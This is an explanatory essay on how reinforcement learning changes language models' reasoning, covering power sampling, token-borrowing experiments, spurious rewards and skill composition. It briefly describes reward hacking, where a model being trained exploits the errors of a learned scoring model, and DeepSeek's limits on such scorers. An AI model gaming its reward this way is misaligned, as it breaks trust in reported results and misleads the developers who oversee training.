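One way to improve credit assignment is to score each step of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a version of GRPO with step scores did better than one that scored only the final result. But accurate step scores are hard to produce. Even in PRM800K, a set of maths solutions that trained people had marked step by step, about 20% of the marks were wrong. DeepSeek had also found that during long training, a model learns to exploit the mistakes of a trained scoring model, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used rules instead of scoring models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*.

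A learned value function estimates how well a task is going before it ends. In chess, for example, a player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without waiting for the end of the game. Older algorithms trained a separate network to make this estimate, but GRPO uses the group's average score instead to save computation. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted that value functions would return and make training more efficient, but said longer training could get the same results without them. Millidge is less optimistic and notes that value functions have so far performed poorly with language models.

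If a stronger model is available, it can give feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes its own attempts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the stronger model. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) used this method to get around sparse rewards. The firm first trained a large teacher with no size limit, then used it to train a version that it could compress to a few kilobytes. On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it can't be the original source of an ability.

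Trainers can also get more out of each pass or fail by choosing better problems. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) proposes giving more attempts to problems for which p(1 − p) is high, where p is the model's success rate. This value is 250 times higher at a success rate of 50% than at 0.1%. The success rate changes as the model learns, so the method keeps updating its estimate. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on easy and medium problems alone gave better results than training on the full set, which also included problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. However, a model that never trains on the hardest problems may never learn to solve them. The paper therefore also suggests rewriting them so that the model reasons backwards, which makes success more likely.

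Some tasks, such as writing a report, have no single right answer to check. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model marks separately. Ten yes-or-no criteria can carry up to ten bits of information, but adding them up into a mark out of ten reduces this to at most 3.5 bits. A rubric also brings back the risk of reward hacking, because a model gives the marks. DeepSeek limited its use of a scoring model trained on preferences between answers to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The position paper *RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused* argues for simple, checkable rewards for this reason. It recommends supervised training first, to give a model a usable way of reasoning, and then reinforcement learning to refine it.

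## Which changes in a model's answers carry the gain

Reinforcement learning changes many things about a model's answers at once. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with about four billion weights, and its score on 120 problems from four years of the AIME maths competition rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Its answers also doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. They consistently began "Alright, I have this problem", and they contained the word "Wait", which often introduces a check, 5.7 times on average, up from 0.3. Any of these changes might explain the better score or just accompany it.

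To find out, the researchers went back to the untrained base model and changed only how it generated its answers. They measured how much of the gain each change recovered:

share recovered = (score with the change − 10.0%) / (19.3% − 10.0%)

They made 16 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likeliest answers even likelier, then software should be able to do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing answers from the base model's own distribution raised to a power:

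new probability ∝ (old probability)^α

The method never checks whether an answer is right. It worked best with α = 4, which means an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A common way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power without looking ahead to what follows. Suppose a model can start with token A, which leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, or with token B, which leads to two different answers with a probability of 30% each. With a power of 4, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so it starts with A 61% of the time. Low temperature gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.6^4, so it starts with A 16% of the time. Karan and Du argue that looking ahead helps with reasoning, where a token can seem likely but lead only to unlikely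 continuations.

Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of every possible answer, so the software approximates it. It writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours more likely text. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next 192 tokens. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes an approximation that needs less computation.

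Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 50% to 75%, compared with 79% after GRPO training. Low temperature alone reached 69%, so power sampling added only about six of the 25 points. On the programming test HumanEval, the model scored 57% with power sampling and 54% after GRPO, though the GRPO training had used only maths problems.

Even those six points may not come from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these approximations don't get close to it with a realistic amount of computing. One later version develops 64 partial answers in parallel, but all 64 final answers had grown from only six beginnings. A much simpler method, which regularly copies the most likely partial answers and drops the rest, produced most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained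 a model to match the power distribution much more closely. The trained model beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already fairly well suited to the task.

Zhang and colleagues used Karan and Du's power sampling with the same settings, apart from the longer token limit. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains part of why the gain was smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points. The gain came entirely from sharpening, since power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

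On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It beat ordinary sampling on the 2025 problems (13.8% against 9.6%), but always taking the most likely token scored 13.3%. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. Power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours likely text may well favour repetition too.

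### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The next experiment used the trained model to guide the base model. At each step, both models ranked the possible next tokens for the same text. If they ranked the same token first, the software sampled a token from the base model as usual; otherwise, it used the trained model's first choice. Both models then continued from the resulting text.

The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, so the base model wrote the other 96% of each answer. The combination scored 18.4% on AIME, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. With only 120 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered all of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

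One problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The base model could factorise the equation and find two families of solutions, but it got the final answer wrong in all 16 attempts. In one combined answer, the model counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, and added them to get 118. The base model's first choice at that point was to start a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait", which led to a check of whether the two families overlapped. The base model wrote most of this check, found that (0, 0) was in both families and corrected the total to 117. The combination solved this problem in 10 of 16 attempts, and the trained model in 15.

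Expressions of doubt supplied by the trained model don't always help. In one geometry problem, the answer assumed that a shape's diagonals lay along the axes. The trained model then supplied "Wait", which was followed by "is that necessarily the case?" The diagonals didn't have to lie along the axes, but the answer kept the assumption and was wrong.

The borrowed four per cent comes to about 250 tokens per answer, and each of them affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The combined answers averaged 6,200 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's, so borrowing tokens also made the answers longer. None of the experiments changed length alone. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, however, since some openings made Olmo-3-7B write much longer answers and score worse.

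### The opening and the later choices

The first borrowed token was always "Alright". To see how much it contributed, Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with this word and continue without help. In a second test, they also started with "Alright" but used the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed.

| How the answer was generated | Score on AIME | Share of the gain |
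|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| "Alright", then the base model | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| "Alright", then the trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The opening of the answer accounts for about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's later tokens as well adds 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Part of that may come from taking a likely token instead of a random one at uncertain points, since using the base model's own most likely tokens there added 1.5 points, though repeated runs of the same model vary by at least that much. The remaining 3.7 points depend on which tokens the trained model chose. The researchers did not test whether the later tokens would help less after a different opening.

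### Forcing the model to write "Wait"

The trained model often writes "Wait", but using a simple rule to insert the word into the base model's answers made them worse. Forcing "Wait" wherever the model began a new section straight after a formula cut the score from 10.0% to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens gave a score of 6.3%. All 282 answers that received six or more insertions under this second rule were wrong, although the trained model uses the word about that often. Making first-person words such as "I" and "we" more likely, as they are in the trained model, did not help either.

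"Wait" helps when there is something to check, as in the problem with the overlapping pairs, but elsewhere it can interrupt reasoning that was going well. Few of the borrowed tokens were words of this kind. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and less than 3% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining".

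The positions where a different token might help were fairly easy to find. A small program given only the base model's uncertainty and the position in the answer could predict where the trained model's probabilities would differ most. Given one such position and one ordinary position, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. But applying power sampling only at the positions it picked out gave a score of 9.8%, no better than the base model's. The base model's uncertainty helps locate these positions but often doesn't show which token belongs there. A more sophisticated rule than those tested might still work.

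### Accuracy without the loss of variety

Reinforcement learning made the model's answers more alike. Across 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (counting the first 300 characters), and the trained model only 3.2. The combination produced 9.7. To see whether this variety was useful, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
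|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model on one attempt, and with 256 attempts it solved about six percentage points more of the problems (confidence interval 0.8 to 11). Its lead over the base model was about as large, but that interval just includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with the odds set to match the combination's pass@1, reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts, so the benefit comes from combining the models within an answer.

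The better choices the model learned in training therefore don't have to come with such a large loss of variety. This also means the trained model's own pass@256 understates how useful those choices are. But the combination isn't practical as a product, because it runs two models for every token.

### Why two tokens were enough in another study

Wang and colleagues, also in October 2026, found that two opening tokens were sometimes enough to match reinforcement learning. They tested mostly on easier problems but also on AIME. The table averages their AIME results for 2024 and 2025 and adds the result from Zhang and colleagues for all four years.

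| Model | Base | With opening | After RL | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B (Wang) | 12% | 23% | 33% | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B (Wang) | 9% | 26% | 24% | 109% |
| Qwen3-4B (Zhang) | 10% | 13% | 19% | 35% |

Difficulty explains part of the disagreement, since Olmo-3-7B's opening did match reinforcement learning on the easier MATH-500. But it can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B matched its trained version on AIME too. Qwen3-14B is more than three times the size of Qwen3-4B and may be better at continuing a good opening without help. Wang and colleagues also allowed 31,744 tokens per answer, almost four times as many as Zhang and colleagues, so a model that reasoned at length after "Alright" was less likely to run out of tokens.

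The strength of the training probably matters as much. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B, but Wang and colleagues' version averaged 13% on AIME 2024 and 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' averaged 23%. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter for 300 steps of 512 attempts each and cut attempts off at 4,096 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used 460 steps of 1,024 attempts, and their trained model's answers on AIME averaged 6,500 tokens. Wang and colleagues' model could never have earned a reward for an answer that long. If Zhang and colleagues had compared their 13.2% for "Alright" with Wang and colleagues' 13%, they might have concluded that one word was enough to match the trained model.

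"Alright" may not be the best opening for Qwen3-4B either. Zhang and colleagues copied it from their trained model, while Wang and colleagues, using a different prompt, searched for an opening for Qwen3-4B and found "To determine". The 35% is therefore a minimum for what the best opening can achieve.

Wang and colleagues found little difference between the models after the first two tokens, which seems to conflict with the other studies, but they averaged the difference at each position over many answers. If the models differ at only 4% of later positions, and at different places in each answer, the average stays small even when the individual differences matter. Together, the results suggest that a good opening can replace light training, or training for problems the model can already nearly solve. On harder problems, a well-trained model gets more of its advantage from later tokens.

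### What the borrowed tokens could contain

Although the base model wrote 96% of each answer, the difficult decisions may be concentrated in the other 4%. Much of a mathematical answer is easy to predict, such as the rest of an equation once the method is clear.

Those tokens can also carry a lot of information. Even if each one were a choice between only two options, 250 of them would carry 250 bits, and an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only 10 bits to specify. The trained model could in principle work out the answer and pass it on through the borrowed tokens. There is no sign that it did this on a large scale, but about 2% of the replacements in the 38 answers were numbers. In one geometry problem, the base model was about to write that a length was 0, and the trained model changed it to 6.

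The trained model also chooses each token based on all the text so far, so it may have written "Wait" after the total of 118 because it learned in training when a count needs checking. The experiment shows that the base model can make good use of such choices, but not that it could have made them itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their results don't show whether training creates new ways of reasoning.

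### Steering instead of borrowing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, gave the base model less specific help. They used trained models' internal values to sort the sentences in those models' answers into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal values that made it produce that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers. Where its next token differed from the trained model's, the trained model's internal values determined which kind of step to encourage, but the base model still generated the words.

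For four models trained with reinforcement learning, Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered an average of 76% of the gain on three sets of maths problems while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, it recovered 11%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean that their method failed to find the right changes.

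The control experiments support the idea that the choice of step matters. In the two models they covered, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. Encouraging a random kind of step at the same places recovered only 20–28%, and pushing the internal values in random directions made the base model worse. These results are consistent with the failure of the fixed "Wait" rules.

The share of the gain that steering recovered varied a good deal around the 76% average. On MATH-500, it was 95% for the smallest model, with half a billion weights, but only 50% for the 7-billion-weight model and 60% for the largest. The larger models had gained more percentage points from training, so steering left more of their gain unexplained. The 7-billion-weight model, for example, went from 64% to 76% with steering and to 88% with training. The tests also used only maths problems and limited answers to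 2,048 tokens, too few for the long answers that Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote on AIME.

The trained model still selected the kind of step that came next, so steering doesn't show that the base model could solve the problems on its own. Using a step at the right time can determine whether a model solves a problem. In the problem with the overlapping pairs, two of the base model's 16 attempts ended at 118, when one short check would have led to the right answer.

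## Does reinforcement learning only bring out what is already there?

With 256 attempts at each problem, Zhang and colleagues' base and trained models solved almost the same share of AIME problems, although the trained model was about twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt. Many researchers conclude from results like this that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable but gives it no new abilities. Their argument has three premises:

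1. If a base model solves a problem within a realistic number of tries, it already has the ability to solve it.
2. For nearly every problem that the trained model solves, the base model finds a valid solution within a few hundred tries.
3. The base model was already likely to write the solutions that the trained model writes.

If all three are true, training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

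Whether the first premise holds depends on how many attempts a model gets and how long each can be. Yue and colleagues, who made the best-known case for this view, allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem of up to 16,384 tokens each, or almost 17 million tokens in total. That seems a fair standard for a maths problem with a known answer, but it suits long tasks less well.

### What repeated sampling found

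Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in maths, programming and questions about images. For maths, they used six sets of problems to test Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a maths version of Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, as well as versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model was almost 30 points ahead with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

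The trained models also solved almost nothing that the starting models couldn't. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, of which the starting model had solved 19. On school maths problems, the trained model's rare correct solutions contained valid reasoning about as often as the starting model's.

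The researchers also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much stronger R1 model, a method called distillation. Distillation raised the share of problems solved, however many attempts the model was allowed. The test can therefore detect new abilities, which makes finding none after reinforcement learning more convincing.

At large numbers of attempts, however, the differences were sometimes tiny. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and on test problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set:

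| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 training steps, with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model scored one point higher than the base model on one test and one point lower on the other. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all six produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500. These results are good evidence that training added little to the range of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that it usually takes abilities away.

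Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied only the 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. It got them right 23.5% of the time on average, so they weren't very hard for it. The result shows that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but provides little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in 10,000 tries.

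In another model, most of the early gain came from learning to format answers so that the grading software could find them. Short training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

The pattern is different on less familiar problems. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that the base model caught up with the trained one on AIME. But on Zebra Puzzles, logic puzzles about matching people to their houses, pets and so on, training expanded the range of problems that models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights could solve. The paper suggests that pre-training text contains far fewer of these puzzles than maths and code problems. If so, Yue and colleagues may have got their result partly because they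 tested subjects that base models had already practised a great deal.

### How likely the solutions were before training

A base model might solve the same problems as a trained model in a different way. To see whether the trained model's solutions were new, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model could predict them. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of log p(token))

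Here p(token) is the probability the base model gave to each token of the answer, and log is the natural logarithm. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The researchers measured the base model's perplexity on 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems. It was about as low as for the most predictable of the base model's own answers, so the researchers concluded that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers.

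Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity can hide the differences that matter because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and depends on four tokens that the base model would each choose only 1% of the time. The answer's perplexity would be less than 2% higher than if the base model were certain of those four tokens, yet the base model would choose all four only once in 100 million attempts. When Zhang and colleagues compared their models token by token, the two differed at only about 4% of positions, so important differences can be this sparse. The base model may have other ways to reach the right answer, but a low perplexity doesn't show that it would find this one.

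### Training with random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, even a bad reward might be enough. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved by:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
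| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and their effects should mostly cancel out. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 80% and 120% of the old probability. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so rewards can always push it up, while penalties stop having an effect at 72%. A token at 10% can reach both limits, at 12% and 8%, so clipping favours what the model already does often.

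One such habit was reasoning in Python code, which the model could not run. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the score to about 58%, and using it in every answer to 61%. With random rewards the score reached about 71%, so the extra code explains at most a little over half of the gain.

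The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. It may also depend on the test, since many of the MATH-500 problems seem to have been in Qwen's pre-training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of these problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training such a model may partly bring out memorized answers. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because its questions came out after the models' pre-training. Correct rewards clearly worked better than the others on this test, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

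*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its random-reward experiments by noting that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses the concern that the training problems had leaked, but not that the test problems had. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. It treats the cause as an open question.

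Some of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that the prompt format didn't suit the untrained Qwen model and probably made it look weaker than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which cost nothing. Du and colleagues made this comparison:

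| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On GSM8K, the examples recovered nearly all of the gain from training. On MATH-500, they recovered about a third, so the objection would not explain most of the gain there.

The starting model and the prompt can both change what random rewards do. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, one version of a model changed more than another when both trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards. When researchers replaced the maths problems with random tokens in another experiment, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem.

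These experiments show that a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from its rewards. Models may still learn from correct rewards, which worked better than random ones on every fresh test and on most models outside the Qwen family.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell what each stage does. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two stages in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pre-trained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained these copies with reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

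Reinforcement learning alone worked surprisingly early in pretraining. In a copy of the model pretrained on only four billion tokens, it raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. From ten billion tokens onwards, it did about as well as the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no worked solutions. When fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute sharpening to the earlier fine-tuning. They suggest that the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined those instead of finding others.

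On six tests unrelated to maths, fine-tuning lowered the model's average score by four to eight points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Averaging the updates from both kinds of training at every step preserved the model's general abilities and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem. However, pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

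This is evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues' findings. Their maths models had no separate fine-tuning stage, and the base models still overtook them. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, whereas some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed hundreds to catch up. They may also differ because a small model early in pre-training has much more left to learn than Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning. Running the Harvard copies 1,024 times per problem would help to separate these explanations.

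The results also depended on what the model already knew. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone was less effective than fine-tuning. Adding ten billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pre-training increased the gain much more than using a model four times as large. Copies with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Some runs on the earliest copies never improved, and the reported gains exclude those runs. Fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per problem also beat reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts, so training on varied, good examples can widen a model's range more than training on its own attempts.

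### Longer training

Most of these experiments used fairly short training runs, and reinforcement learning may need more time to produce something new. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. When progress leveled off, they traced this to a schedule that had shrunk the size of each update, so they trained for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size. The share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Their other measurements of this kind had margins of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the gain is suggestive but imprecise.

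In Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training had the opposite effect. The model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 63.9% at step 450. But that run had only 2,000 training problems and used 128 of them per step, so by the end the model had practised each one about 29 times. Its pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems, which suggests it was learning the training problems more than general skills. The fall in pass@256 may therefore come from repetition, and a long run with many varied problems could turn out differently.

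### Learning to combine skills

A model could also gain a new ability by learning to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with artificial functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, applying f and then g to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". They first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result of another.

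The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, provided that the model already knew that task's basic operations. Further next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone made the model good at those functions but left it unable to combine them. Yuan and colleagues argue that the studies that found only sharpening used tasks the base model could already do fairly well with repeated attempts, which left little room for expansion.

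Other controlled experiments support them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small model whose pre-training data the researchers knew completely. After training with only a right-or-wrong reward, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. Their trained models could handle more numbers than in training and wrote expressions with new structures, but still struggled with some deeply nested expressions.

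Similar gains appear with ordinary maths problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the originals. The score rose from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

However, models don't always learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of maths skills separately often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a completely different strategy, scores stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems only if their earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement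 learning gave no improvement, although the models could solve the individual parts.

The difference may depend on whether the model sometimes succeeds at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues found that practice on simple combinations was enough, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five problems. A model that has never linked two problems would rarely finish a chain that long, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. On this view, reinforcement learning can build an ability in stages, but only if each stage is close enough to what the model can already do.

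### When greater reliability becomes a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues found that practice on single steps can be enough for a model to solve multi-step problems when the steps are easy to link. They invented four systems of algebra, with operations based on sources such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube and the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and they solved this 22.6% about 60% of the time on average.

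This seems to conflict with the finding by Yuan and colleagues that practice on single functions was not enough. The models could probably already work through a chain of operations one at a time, so mistakes in the individual steps held them back. A model's accuracy on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole chain well, which supports this explanation. The training also made Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly kept those skills.

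Better single steps matter this much because errors multiply along a chain. For a task with twenty independent steps and a 50% success rate on each, the chance of finishing is:

0.5^20 ≈ 0.00000095, or about one in a million

If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance becomes:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, or 36%

The change looks very different depending on whether a tester measures one step or the whole task:

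| | One step, 1 try | One step, 10 tries | Whole task, 1 try | Whole task, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| After training | 95% | 100% | 36% | 100% |

The untrained model would need about 465,000 attempts at the whole task to match one attempt by the trained model, even though training looks like mere sharpening on single steps. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is almost five billion tokens. Anyone with a normal budget could therefore get the model to do the task only after training.

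The same arithmetic shows why practice on easier tasks helps. If all 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1's training run had been at this one task, and the model had never improved, only about five would have succeeded. Shorter tasks that use the same steps would give the model far more successes to learn from.

The answer changes if a program can check each step as soon as the model writes it. The untrained model could then retry each step until the step was correct, which would take two tries per step on average, or about 40 for the whole task. With such a checker, the untrained model already had the ability, and training only reduced the number of tries it needed. Few real tasks have such a checker. Proof-checking software, for instance, can reject an invalid step but usually can't determine whether a valid step leads towards the proof.

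The argument that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities is therefore strongest for short problems in familiar subjects, where a base model can find the solution in a few hundred tries. It is much weaker for long tasks, because a base model that can do every step may still have almost no chance of finishing.

### From small models to the largest systems

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion weights, and the largest in the Harvard study had four billion. They also received less training. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1's run.

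Greater model size could affect the result in either direction. A larger base model has probably learned more in pre-training, so reinforcement learning has more to bring out. But it also solves hard problems more often, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward and build on. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that the effect on pass@k changed with model size even within one task, and suggests that stronger base models may find new lines of reasoning more easily. Outsiders can't test this on the leading commercial models because the earlier versions of those models haven't been released.

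Those models have produced results that were not in their training data. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). That is roughly a century of work for a single agent. Training may have made each step more reliable, but the agents could also try many approaches at once, and tools for checking their work could stop mistakes from building up.

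The proof therefore shows what the whole system can do, but not how much of that came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test this by giving the model from before that training the same tools and the same number of agents. If the agents still found a proof, the earlier model could already do this, at least when run for a total of a century. If they failed, the training had made a difference that this much extra computation could not replace.

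## How evaluations and training environments shape what generalises

Formal proofs suit reinforcement learning because software can check every line. For most other work, somebody has to build a task and find a way to score it before a model can train on it. Developers therefore choose which abilities to reward, and the finished model's value depends on how far the improvement generalises beyond the tasks they chose.

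### What an environment contains

An environment is a task, the tools to act on it and a rule for scoring, packaged for training a model by reinforcement learning. To build one for programming, a developer might take an old copy of a real project that contained a bug. The environment would then consist of:

- the project's files as they stood before anyone fixed the bug
- an instruction that describes the problem
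- an editor and a command line
- a limit on time or tokens
- unit tests that fail on the original files and pass once the bug is gone

Software restores the files before every attempt, so a model can try the same bug eight times or 8,000 times.

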